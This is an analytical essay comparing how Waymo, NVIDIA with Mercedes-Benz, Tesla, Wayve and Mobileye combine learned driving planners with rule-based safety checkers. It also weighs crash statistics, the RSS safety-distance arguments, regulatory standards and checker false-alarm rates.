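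Mobileye and Waymo both combine fast reactions with slower reasoning. Mobileye restricts its vision-language model to advice, while Waymo lets a generative model produce the trajectory and puts a checker between that model and the controls.

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the checker compares every trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo also calls the checker "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. This may mean that the limits are explicit but a learned model helps decide whether a trajectory respects them. For example, a program can calculate stopping distance with a formula, but may need a learned model to judge whether another driver is giving way.

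Waymo's design differs from the Simplex architecture, which protects against a complicated component by letting a simple, verified one override it. If Waymo's checker contains large networks, Waymo needs evidence that the checker itself is reliable. The checker may also depend on the model it checks. Waymo calls it independent, but the 2025 post lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of the decoder that generates the trajectory. The description doesn't specify how much the checker relies on those signals or what replaces a rejected trajectory.

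Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at the scale of its service. Axios points out that stricter standards would also favour Waymo over newer competitors. Thirumalai gives no figures, so other companies cannot repeat the comparison or learn how far the end-to-end systems fell short. The 200 million miles do not provide those figures, because they reflect the combined performance of the planner and the checker.

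### NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz: two driving stacks

A driving stack is the complete software that turns a car's sensor data into control commands. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end stack, which does the core driving, with a classical stack, which adds redundancy and safety limits. According to NVIDIA's product page, the classical stack has its own perception and planning, and the end-to-end stack runs a model called Alpamayo. Alpamayo produces a trajectory and an explanation in words of what it is about to do.

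In a January 2026 keynote, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained that the company runs its learned driving stack, Alpamayo, and a classical stack at the same time. A "policy and safety evaluator" lets Alpamayo drive where its confidence that Alpamayo can handle the situation safely is sufficient. Otherwise, it gives control to the classical stack, which NVIDIA spent six or seven years building. Huang said NVIDIA keeps both because nobody could know a learned stack was perfectly safe without driving it forever.

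A classical stack is a more capable fallback than an emergency stop. If the evaluator's confidence in Alpamayo drops during the merge, the classical stack can slow the car and look for a gap behind the van. But the confidence may drop because the situation is unusual, and unusual situations are also difficult for software that engineers wrote for familiar ones. NVIDIA's two stacks may fail together less often than Mosaic's two planners did, but Huang gave no figures.

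Testing confidence is also different from checking compliance with a rule. If Alpamayo wrongly predicts with high confidence that the van will slow down, a confidence test might let the car pull out, while a distance rule would stop it. Huang did not explain how the evaluator measures confidence or whether it also checks the trajectory. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* recommends using both uncertainty estimates and guardrails around generative AI, so the car may use both.

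Rules may also act at a third point. Schweiger (2026), in *NVIDIA's Driving Model Poses a Challenge to Mobileye*, reports that Alpamayo passes its trajectory to a classical control layer, which applies safety constraints and operates the steering and brakes. Huang listed a trajectory among the model's outputs, though he also described the model as trained from "camera in to actuation out", which sounds more direct.

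Neither Mercedes-Benz nor NVIDIA states which sensors or chips each stack uses, so it is also unclear how much hardware the stacks share. *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO*, Mercedes-Benz's page about the assistance system, lists ten cameras, five radar sensors and twelve ultrasonic sensors. It gives the computer's capacity as 254 trillion operations per second, which is NVIDIA's figure for a single Orin chip, but Huang spoke of two. If both stacks depend on the same front camera, dirt on the lens could affect both. This is less serious with a driver watching the road than in a driverless car.

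Journalists have tried the resulting system. La Rocco's *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* describes it as cautious: it obeyed speed limits, waited longer than necessary in city traffic and left gaps unused. During a ride through Berlin it handled cargo bikes and roadworks without help, but it made one right turn so briskly that a cyclist had to swerve around the car. A test ride can show this behaviour, but not whether Alpamayo or the classical stack was driving, or whether the evaluator assessed a switch.

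The launch has taken longer than Huang expected. In January 2026, he announced the car for American roads in the first quarter and for Europe in the second. By November, *Mercedes Now Available With Hands-Free Highway Driving In The U.S* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Californian customers would get the system late in the year, with help on some city streets from early 2027. According to La Rocco, selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich were also due to get early access at the end of 2026. Mercedes-Benz expects the system to be generally available in Germany and the United States in the first half of 2027. In both countries, the driver must supervise it.

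### Rules in the training reward

GM uses explicit rules in training as well as in the car. Agarwal lists rewards for progress and safety, and penalties for collisions and crossing boundaries. A planner that has learned to avoid these penalties should propose fewer plans that the guardrails reject.

Rules used in both the reward and the guardrails can be undermined by the same error. GM's reward relies on perception outputs that the guardrails can also use. If those outputs regularly place the road edge half a metre too far out, the planner can learn to drive too close to the real edge, and the guardrails may then allow it. Developers would need an independent measurement of the road edge to discover the error.

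Waymo's training uses a separate model, the Critic, to evaluate the driving. It assesses safety, compliance with traffic law, smoothness and comfort. Waymo uses it in two ways:

- In simulation, the Critic helps to train the planner by reinforcement learning.
- On real roads, the Critic picks out poor driving from the cars' recordings. Waymo generates better alternatives, trains the planner on them and tests the new version in simulation before releasing it.

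Like DriveVer's learned verifier, the Critic does not set explicit limits, even where it judges compliance with traffic law. Waymo argues that a planner without a good Critic would be "grading its own homework", but the company develops the planner, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model. A misunderstanding in that model, for example about how cyclists behave near parked cars, could affect all three. Waymo's real-world recordings offer some protection because they show what cyclists actually did.

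### Tesla: one network and no disclosed rule layer

In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, says the company gave up its earlier modular software because human preferences were too hard to write in code. For example, a driver approaching an obstacle can brake early and gently or late and hard, and the best choice depends on the speed and the situation. He acknowledges that the modular design was easier to debug.

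Elluswamy's main example is a large puddle on a two-way road. A rule against entering the oncoming lane would send the car through the water. In the video he shows, the road ahead is clear, and the car uses the oncoming lane to drive around the puddle. To program this explicitly, an engineer would have to assign numbers to both the unpleasantness of the puddle and the risk of the oncoming lane. The example is a good argument against writing the planner by hand, but it is less relevant to a safety envelope, which could allow the detour as long as any oncoming car was far enough away. Elluswamy does not discuss combining a learned planner with such an envelope.

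*Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) describes a single network that takes in camera images, maps, navigation and the car's own motion, and outputs the next steering and acceleration command. RSS could restrict such a command, but a trajectory checker would have less information than in the other designs, because the command covers only the next moment. The checker would have to predict the later commands before it could test where the car was going.

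The network can also output the vehicles, traffic lights and road boundaries it detects, or a description of the scene in words. Engineers use these outputs to trace mistakes. If the car parks too close to another, they can check whether the network got the other car's shape wrong. Elluswamy considers this a way to obtain guarantees about rare situations, but he doesn't describe any mechanism that would stop the car if the network identified a road as closed and steered into it anyway.

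Tesla tests new versions of its driving software in a neural-network simulator that generates video for all eight cameras. Engineers replayed a scene in which an earlier version had driven too close to a person walking a dog at night and the driver had intervened. With the newer software, the car left more room. Engineers can also alter a recording so that a vehicle cuts in. The 2025 talk mentions reinforcement learning in this simulator, with a check that the car avoids collisions over long drives, so Tesla may apply at least one simple rule during training.

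Two chips in the car run copies of the networks and cross-check each other. Each has redundant power and sensor connections, and either can drive if the other fails. This protects against broken hardware but not against an error that every copy contains, a limitation that Sha and colleagues pointed out in 1995 for identical computers.

By June 2026, Tesla was running driverless taxis in Austin, Houston and Dallas and had supplied its supervised driving software to 1.3 million cars worldwide. Elluswamy did not mention a rule layer in his conference talks, but the cars may still have one, since short talks leave out a great deal. Without a published description, nobody outside the company can test what limits the network's commands, or whether anything does.

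### Wayve and the different systems behind one Mercedes name

The British company Wayve also trains one network for the whole driving task. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Wayve expects this to help its cars adapt to new cities. But Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that developers cannot just add data and hope that hallucinations disappear. He wants an end-to-end architecture that is functionally safe and supports a behavioural safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car drives safely.

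Several designs would fit that description, including a rule-based checker and a second learned model. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan's investment announcement mentions Wayve's "safety-by-design architecture" but does not explain it. IoT Insider describes the system as less reliant on detailed maps and hand-coded rules, so it may still use some rules. Wayve has stated more clearly than Tesla that the architecture itself must contribute to safety, but it has not disclosed how.

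Wayve has begun offering rides through Uber in London, with a trained and licensed driver supervising each car. Drivers should be able to buy cars with its software from 2027, starting with hands-off assistance that they must supervise.

Mercedes-Benz has a partnership with NVIDIA and has also chosen Wayve for one of its future models. In China, it already sells MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO in the CLA, in a version it developed with the Chinese company Momenta. This version has the same name and basic function as the NVIDIA version, but Mercedes-Benz does not describe where explicit rules act in it or whether it has a second driving stack. Evidence about the American and German cars therefore may not apply to the Chinese ones.

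## Is a verifiable guardrail necessary?

Tesla carries passengers without a driver and has disclosed no rule layer in its cars. Mobileye says a driverless car needs explicit limits that can be proven correct. It argues that road testing cannot show a learned planner to be safe enough, that a planner trained by imitation copies common mistakes, that building in knowledge reduces the training data needed, and that good average safety does not excuse an unreasonable risk. These arguments are independent, so some may be right even if others are wrong.

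### What road miles can prove

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state the argument about testing as a lemma. Suppose that a car has an accident with probability p in each hour, that p is below 0.1 and that the hours are independent. The car drives for 1/p hours. Because 1 − x is at least e^(−2x) for such small values, the probability that it has no accident is

(1 − p)^(1/p) ≥ e^(−2) ≈ 14%

For very rare accidents, the true figure is close to the 37% that the constant-rate formula gives, so an accident-free test of this length proves little.

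By this reasoning, a company needs to drive more than 30 million miles to show that its cars match human drivers on fatal accidents, and 30 billion to show that they meet Mobileye's target of a thousandfold improvement. It has to start again after every change to the planning software. The miles may also be driven on empty roads, where driving is easy.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject simulation as a way around this. Suppose engineers confirm that a simulator predicts one planner's accident rate almost perfectly, and then change the planner. With a probability of one in 100 million, the new version does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The old planner never did this, so nobody has checked how the simulated drivers react to it.

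The lemma is correct, but driverless fleets have since driven more than the smaller of the two mileage figures. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 on its Safety Impact page. It compares its crashes with police records from the same areas, weighted towards the districts where its cars drive most. The counts in the table are approximate and calculated from the published percentages. The ranges are 95% Poisson intervals that treat the human rate as exact.

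| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

For all three outcomes, chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. The reduction varies a great deal by type of crash, though. These figures are for crashes with any injury:

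| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's total. The page includes crashes regardless of fault and does not separate out those in which someone hit a Waymo from behind, which a planner can do little to prevent. Waymo had nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment against an expected 13, too small a difference to rule out chance.

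Waymo produced these figures itself, but outside researchers have reached similar ones. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024, excluding duplicates and incidents that a person would not normally report to the police. That left 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. Waymo also had 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

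*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for the general driving population and 90% lower than for the latest human-driven vehicles, many of which have modern driver assistance. The age of the human-driven cars therefore does not explain most of Waymo's advantage.

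The human benchmark still includes drunk and tired drivers. It excludes motorways, and none of the cities has much snow. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how the cars would handle a motorway merge like the one with the van.

### Deaths, and the thousandfold target

CleanTechnica's *why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) argues that rare events require billions of miles of data. The existing mileage is enough to show that Waymo does better than the average human driver in its cities on injuries, including serious ones. The evidence on deaths is borderline. At the human rate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use, 271 million miles would produce about nine fatal crashes. Waymo had three crashes in the combined category of serious injury and death. Even if all three had been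 fatal, a fleet with the human rate would have only a 2% chance of having so few. But the human rate is a rough national figure, and the true rate on the streets where Waymo drives may be lower, which would make the result less convincing.

Waymo has less than 1% of the miles needed to verify a target of one fatal accident per billion hours. Whether that matters depends on whether the target is right. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale* presents Mobileye's reasoning that a tenfold improvement on human drivers would be a huge achievement for society, but would still leave the operator of a large fleet with an unbearable accident rate of one every day. A thousandfold improvement would reduce that to one every three months.

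Waymo's experience is some evidence against this. Its fleet drove about 17 million miles a month in the spring of 2026, which at its average rate means an injury crash every two or three days. Many of those crashes are other drivers' fault, and most of the injuries are not serious, so this is a weaker test than the one Mobileye has in mind. Still, the service has kept growing with an injury rate about one-sixth that of human drivers.

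A fleet of this size also weakens the argument about software changes. If every car received a new version on the same day, the fleet would drive two million miles with it in about four days. Over that distance, human drivers would have seven or eight injury crashes and Waymo, at its present rate, would have one or two, a difference that is usually large enough to detect. For serious injuries, about 14 million miles without a case would be enough, which the fleet would drive in less than a month. For the thousandfold target, the same fleet would need more than 400 years.

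But these miles are driven after the release, so passengers and other road users bear the risk if the new version is bad. Before each release, Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether the version is safe enough, and it later uses its crash record to check whether that process worked. This is reasonable, but it assumes that a process that has produced good versions will produce another.

Waymo runs a checker on its planner's trajectories, so its record also does not show that a car can do without a guardrail. A guardrail does not remove the need for statistics, because the RSS proof covers only the car's decisions. The quality of the car's perception and the behaviour of real drivers must still be measured.

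### Copying what drivers usually do

Mobileye's second argument is that imitation favours behaviour that is "common & incorrect" over behaviour that is "rare & correct". Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz write the training goal of an end-to-end system as maximising P(y | x), the probability of the trajectory y that a human would take, given the preceding video x. For example, most drivers slow down at a stop sign without coming to a complete stop. If nine in ten do this, a network that always chooses the most probable trajectory will roll through every time, and so obey the sign less often than the people it learned from.

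Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz call this the alignment problem of self-driving cars, and also mention queue-cutting and reckless driving. Their solution is RSS, which they say separates correct from incorrect behaviour. That is true for reckless drivers, who break its distance rules. But RSS permits a rolling stop at an empty junction, where the car can't violate anyone's right of way, and a rude cut-in that leaves a large enough gap. The rolling stop is a better argument for a trajectory checker with traffic rules, such as SafetyNet, than for RSS.

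Developers can also correct the behaviour in training, by removing the rolling stops from the recordings or by using reinforcement learning to penalise them. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz acknowledge this when they explain that language models use human feedback as a reward for this reason. Mobileye's *Driving Policy* describes how the company trains its planner with reinforcement learning, by "rewarding good behavior and punishing bad behavior". The objection therefore applies to pure imitation, which few companies now claim to use. Waymo trains its planner with a Critic, and Tesla has described reinforcement learning in its simulator.

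Mobileye argues that someone has to decide that a full stop is correct and a rolling stop is not, and then write a filter or a reward that expresses the decision. Its presentation describes this as moving "glue code", the hand-written part of the software, offline. On this view, explicit rules are still necessary, but they need not run in the car.

A rule in the car adds certainty about the cases it covers. A network trained with a penalty for breaking the rule may still roll through a stop sign in conditions that were rare in training, whereas a checker can test every trajectory against the sign, provided that perception detects it. The case for a run-time check is much stronger for merging than for stop signs, because an occasional merge into an occupied lane could kill someone, while an occasional rolling stop on an empty road does little harm.

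### How much knowledge to build in

The third argument comes from the bias-variance tradeoff. Bias is error that arises because a system's structure cannot fully represent the world, and variance is error from fitting the training examples too closely. When engineers build in abstractions, such as a separate list of objects or a formula for stopping distance, the network has less to learn, so its variance falls, but its bias may rise.

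A simple model shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that variance shrinks in proportion to the number of examples, n. A system with built-in abstractions has a total error of B + v/n, where B comes from bias. A system that learns everything has no such bias but a larger variance, V/n. The second system becomes better once

n > (V − v)/B

Abstractions help when data is scarce, but with enough data a planner does better without them, unless they introduce no bias. This suggests treating abstractions differently depending on how much bias they introduce. A stopping-distance formula introduces hardly any as long as its inputs are right, because the physics of braking is well understood. An object list without a field for headlights, however, loses information that no amount of data can restore.

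In 2024, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz pointed out that even the largest language models struggled to multiply large numbers, and that developers solved this by letting the models call a calculator. In their analogy, RSS and formulas such as time to contact would serve as the car's calculator. The analogy works for distances, where a correct formula exists, but not for judging whether the van's driver will give way, because nobody has a formula for that.

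They add that collecting more driving data may eventually do little to improve safety. If a car has ten kinds of dangerous failure, each occurring once in a million hours, then after ten million hours the developer has encountered each about ten times and can correct them all. If there are instead a million kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion hours, the total failure rate is the same, but after ten million hours the developer has encountered only about a hundred kinds, and correcting them removes 0.01% of the risk.

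Nobody knows which description fits driving better. The second assumes that each correction helps with only one kind of failure, but a network that learns to stop for an overturned lorry may also learn to stop for a fallen crane. Mobileye supports the pessimistic view with public tracking data from 2024 on Tesla's driver assistance, which showed only gradual improvement between versions. Tesla has since begun driverless service in three cities, so those data don't describe its current software. Even for the older versions, they could not show whether progress was slow because rules were missing or for some other reason, such as the lack of lidar.

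Even if the whole argument is right, it supports building knowledge into the system somewhere, which is different from putting a verifiable limit on the output. The object list in GM's design is an abstraction, but nobody can prove that it is complete. According to the presentation, Mobileye's own network has an extra end-to-end output that produces control commands directly, which the company considers acceptable as a less reliable, redundant component. Shortcut learning, the company's other objection to training one network on every sensor, also concerns how to combine sensors, not whether to check the result.

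### Risks that a good average does not excuse

In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) set two requirements for a self-driving system. Its mean time between failures must be at least as good as that of human drivers, and it must eliminate unreasonable risk, with its provider openly stating where reasonable risk ends. They consider the first requirement insufficient because human statistics are worsened by illegal and careless driving, including drunk driving and texting, which a machine cannot do. People also expect a driver to take care of others, whatever the driver's accident record.

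Suppose a car prevents 900 of every 1,000 injury crashes but causes ten new ones by driving through school crossings at full speed. It reduces injury crashes by 89%, yet few people would accept it, because the ten crashes are easy to foresee and avoid. Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, likewise describes safety as satisfying several constraints instead of minimising one overall risk.

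This is Mobileye's best argument, and Waymo largely accepts the premise. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes how Waymo assesses the remaining risk before it approves a new deployment. For collision avoidance, Waymo also compares its software with a model of a sober driver whose eyes are on the danger, a stricter standard than the average human driver.

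Mobileye wants to state the boundary in advance, as formulas with public values, while Waymo sets criteria for a review in which people judge the evidence for each release. Outsiders can check a formula more easily, and a company cannot quietly relax it when a launch is late. But reviewers can consider dangers that no formula covers, such as the fallen power line behind the police officer.

Whether a stated boundary requires a checker in the car depends on what "eliminate" means. If it means that the planner must never cross the boundary, testing is not enough, because tests can only show that violations are rare. No one can yet prove that a network with millions of weights will never cross it, so the only practical way to meet the requirement is to add a simpler component that enforces the limit. If "eliminate" means "reduce to an acceptable level", it may be enough for a company to publish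 the limit and test its planner against it in simulation.

### What zero policy failures would mean

Mobileye's safety methodology page sets different goals for perception and driving policy. Engineers can count perception errors because there is a ground truth, such as whether a car is ahead. Driving policy has no ground truth, so two careful people may disagree about whether to yield at a junction, and they often judge after a crash, when they already know the outcome. Mobileye therefore wants regulators to define what counts as a policy failure. It then aims for a policy with "zero events", or an infinite mean time between failures, and says that RSS achieves this.

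For example, regulators would choose the highest speed that it is reasonable to assume for a child hidden behind parked cars. If the child comes out faster than this and the car hits them, the policy has not failed.

The zero failure count therefore follows from the definition. At 25 m/s, a car that assumes the vehicle ahead will brake at no more than 8 m/s² follows at 58 metres and may hit a Porsche that brakes as hard as it can. A car that allows for the Porsche's brakes follows at 72 metres and will not hit it, yet both policies have zero failures. The count would be zero whatever maximum braking the regulator chose, so it can't be used to estimate how many people get hurt.

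The definition is still useful because it turns an unknown failure rate into a public decision about which risks to accept, and because it lets an investigator establish after a crash whether the car kept to the rules. But a regulator who counted only policy failures could not discover that the assumptions were wrong. To avoid this problem, any authority that adopted RSS would need to count crashes regardless of fault, as Waymo and IIHS do.

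The claim also requires correct software and accurate perception. Mobileye handles perception separately and defines a perception error as one that makes a crash inevitable. A misjudged speed that only makes a crash more likely could therefore count as neither a perception error nor a planning error.

### What approval rules ask for

Regulators have mostly asked for results or a convincing argument, without prescribing a separate checker. UN Regulation 157 uses a simulated driver as a benchmark and leaves the design to the manufacturer. ISO 21448, an international standard, covers dangers that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera network overlooks a van. It describes how to find the situations that trigger such failures and how to reduce the risk. UL 4600, an American standard, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover. Both standards, like IEEE 2846,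 leave the architecture to the developer.

The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles includes requirements for a company's safety management system, meaning its processes and responsibilities for managing safety. Mobileye (2026) reports that the certification body TÜV SÜD issued a "formal recommendation" of the company's system in March 2026, after a year-long review of how Mobileye organises development, testing and deployment at several locations.

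Mobileye's post describes a TÜV SÜD audit of how the company works. Its headline says that TÜV SÜD "certifies" Mobileye's safety approach, which could be misread as an endorsement of RSS or approval of a vehicle. An organisation can have sound processes and still choose a bad value for the front car's braking, and a company without any rule layer could in principle pass the same kind of audit.

In the United States, the federal reporting order covers crashes, but IIHS points out that companies do not have to disclose how far their cars have driven. A company that reports five crashes may be very safe or very dangerous, depending on its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and covers every company that reports, but cannot show how often any company's cars crash.

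None of these rules legally requires a verifiable guardrail. A safety case does give the developer a reason to have one, because the developer must explain why the car will not pull out in front of the van. A proof that the checker rejects such trajectories is a shorter argument than one built on millions of test scenes, though the assessor still has to ask what happens when the perception system fails to detect the van.

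### Who gains from each standard

Mobileye sells a system built around RSS and plans a robotaxi business. If regulators required stated boundaries with proofs, Mobileye would already have them, while Tesla and Wayve might have to add a layer. RSS also limits the crashes for which a manufacturer counts as responsible. These interests don't make the mathematics wrong, but they are another reason for public approval of the values.

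A standard based on road miles would favour Waymo, whose published record of 271 million miles is by far the largest. A newcomer with safer software would need years to match it. A safety case written and judged by the developer suits any company that wants to keep its design secret. Tesla in particular benefits from the present American arrangement, which does not require it to disclose a rule layer or its driverless mileage.

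Mileage would be the easier of the two to require, because it reveals nothing about the design. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that researchers and some members of Congress have long complained about the poor data. Tesla and Waymo both operate in Austin, where Waymo reports about 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.3 for human drivers. Data on a few million driverless Tesla miles there, including crashes, would show whether Tesla's rate is closer to Waymo's or to that of human drivers. The comparison could not isolate the effect of a checker, because the two companies also use different sensors and maps. But if Tesla's rate were as low as Waymo's, it would be much harder to argue that a car needs a disclosed, verifiable guardrail to be safer than a human driver.

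## Can hand-written rules keep up with learned driving?

Many engineers who build learned planners doubt that hand-written safety limits will stay useful. Hand-written planners fell behind because nobody could write a rule for every situation, and hand-written limits might fail for the same reason. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios. Sequoia Capital says that Wayve has taken its network to hundreds of cities without detailed maps, and that the network adapts to a new environment in weeks. Having to revise rules for each city would slow that expansion.

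Waymo accepts much of this argument for the planner, though it keeps a checker. It replaced many small specialised programs with a few large models so that data, rather than "brittle human priors", would determine what matters on the road. The remaining dispute is about the limits around the planner.

### Rules cover only what their authors named

In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Ashok Elluswamy shows a car waiting for chickens, including one straggler, to cross the road. In another clip, geese stand in the way and don't intend to cross, so the car backs up and drives around them. Elluswamy says the birds' leg movements show what they intend, and jokes that a modular system would need a "chicken leg detector". In a third clip, a vehicle ahead turns more sharply than a lane change requires. The Tesla brakes hard before that vehicle hits the barrier, when a distance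 rule might well have let the Tesla continue.

An envelope has an easier job than the planner. It only needs to know that geese are on the road, not what they will do. The planner can still choose to wait for a straggler or brake early for a skidding car. Vitelli and colleagues noted in 2021 that engineers have to add or retune terms in a hand-written planner's cost function for each new kind of situation, while hard constraints such as avoiding obstacles take far less work. The physics behind these constraints also stays the same when the planner changes. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 25 m/s needs 39 metres to stop with any planner.

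How much a rule covers depends on its wording. "Do not drive into occupied space" covers chickens, mattresses and overturned lorries, though it may also stop the car for a paper bag. A rule that lists types of road user covers only those types. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026) adds a list-based rule to an end-to-end planner for a simulated driving competition. Its emergency brake responds to people, bicycles, cars, motorcycles, buses, trains and trucks, so it would not stop the car for a chicken or a fallen tree.

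The competition's simulator gives a drive zero points if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays more than four metres from the recorded path. Hiratsuka and colleagues ran the same 150 scenes twice, and the brake reduced the average number of scenes with an at-fault collision from 34 to 11. In the first run with the brake, 64% of the points still lost were due to cars leaving the road or the permitted corridor, which braking cannot prevent.

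The team considered a rule limiting the car's distance from the planned route, but no threshold would have separated the cars that left the road from those that drove successfully. The cars that left the road were typically only 0.67 metres from the route, about as far as cars in successful drives. A rule about the road edge might have worked, but the system had no program to locate the edge. The coverage objection is right in this case, because the failure was hard to turn into a rule even though it was easy to name.

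Rules can also be too broad. SafetyNet's checker rejects any trajectory that runs a red light, but a police officer may wave the car through one. The checker then needs an exception, which depends on a person or system reading the officer's gesture correctly.

### A list of objects that the network may never produce

A checker can apply a distance rule to a van only if the van has been detected and its position and speed estimated. Elluswamy argues that passing such descriptions from perception to planning creates "leaky abstractions", because the descriptions leave out detail and uncertainty. Waymo also connects its components with learned embeddings, which are internal lists of numbers that carry more information than an object list. A checker cannot compare these numbers with a stopping distance unless another program decodes them, and a network that goes straight from pixels to steering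 may never form an object list.

Hiratsuka and colleagues had exactly this problem. Their planner puts out acceleration and curvature values for the next 2.5 seconds and no objects. They solved it by giving the brake its own detector, a freely available network that needs about 0.2 gigabytes of memory, compared with 11.6 for the planner. The detector draws a box around each road user in the camera image. The brake projects the bottom of the box onto the road and picks the nearest obstacle within 1.3 metres of the planned path. From the distance d to this obstacle and the closing speed c, it calculates

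g = d − 2.5 − 0.4c

a = c²/2g

Here g is the distance available for braking, after allowing for a 0.4-second delay and a final gap of 2.5 metres, and a is the required braking rate. The brake acts if a exceeds 3 m/s² or no braking distance is left. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, it acts when the obstacle is about 23 metres away.

The missing object list is therefore easy to replace, but the replacement may be cruder than the planner's own representation of the scene. When a parked car is at an angle to the camera, the corners of its box extend beyond its wheels, so the car can appear to be in the lane. An early version of the brake intervened needlessly in 29 of 46 harmless drives. Hiratsuka and colleagues then used only the middle of each box and narrowed the corridor. They tested different settings on recordings of 41 drives that ended in a front collision and 62 without incident.

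| Setting | Braked at least 1 s before the collision (of 41) | Braked in a harmless drive (of 62) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole box, 1.6 m either side of the path | 36 | 38 |
| Middle of the box, 1.3 m (chosen) | 29 | 19 |
| As chosen, but acts later | 24 | 15 |

Six of the 12 at-fault collisions that remained in the first run involved obstacles about two metres to the side, which entered the narrow corridor too late or not at all. The brake may also do worse on other scenes, because the team chose the settings using the same scenes it tested on. A separate radar channel would catch some of the obstacles the camera misses, and would measure distance better than estimating it from a bounding box and assuming the road is flat.

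### Merges that the worst case forbids

Suppose a car is merging between two vehicles, and all three are travelling at 25 m/s. With the values from the first RSS example, the car needs 58 metres in front and 58 behind. With five metres for the car itself, the gap must be 121 metres long, or 4.9 seconds at that speed. A driver who accepts one second on either side needs a gap of only 55 metres.

If the gaps in the traffic follow an exponential distribution with an average of two seconds, about one gap in three is long enough for this driver and one in eleven for the RSS car. The RSS car may have to stop if its lane is about to end.

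Strauss and Mitsch proved that no formula can give a shorter safe distance without different assumptions. If the car and the vehicle behind it are both assumed to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, each safe distance falls to 30 metres and more than a quarter of the gaps become long enough. However, a crash becomes possible if either vehicle brakes less hard than assumed.

A skilled merge also involves more than the single decision assumed in the objection, because much of it happens before the car changes lanes. The driver indicates, matches the traffic's speed, moves towards the line and waits for someone to make room. RSS allows all of this as long as the sideways distance stays safe, and a learned planner may be better at it than a hand-written one. Sequoia Capital reports that Wayve's models learned to edge forward cautiously at blind turns, which RSS would also allow at a low enough speed.

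RSS forbids a car from forcing its way into a short gap on the assumption that the driver behind will brake. People do this every day in heavy traffic, usually without a crash. An RSS car will merge less readily than human drivers, much as SafetyNet drove more passively than its planner did alone.

### Why false alarms come to dominate

A checker can become less useful even though nothing about it has changed. Consider an invented one that catches 95% of unsafe plans and wrongly rejects one safe plan in 1,000. If h is the share of unsafe plans it catches, f the share of safe plans it rejects and p the share of all plans that are unsafe, then the share of its rejections that are right is

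hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

The table applies this to a million plans.

| Unsafe plans | Rightly rejected | Wrongly rejected | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 1% |

As the planner improves, the checker makes fewer correct rejections but still rejects about as many safe plans. For half of its rejections to be correct in the last row, the checker could reject only about one in every 105,000 safe plans.

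Real checkers can be further from this than the invented one. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a last-resort brake for automated cars. In trials where something crossed the car's path, the brake acted in 76% of the avoidable collisions and 1.12% of the harmless crossings. If one crossing in 10,000 were dangerous, fewer than 1% of its interventions would be right. In a second set of trials, where the vehicle in front braked, it missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. But that set included only 18 harmless trials, four of which triggered the brake, so it gives almost no information about false alarms.

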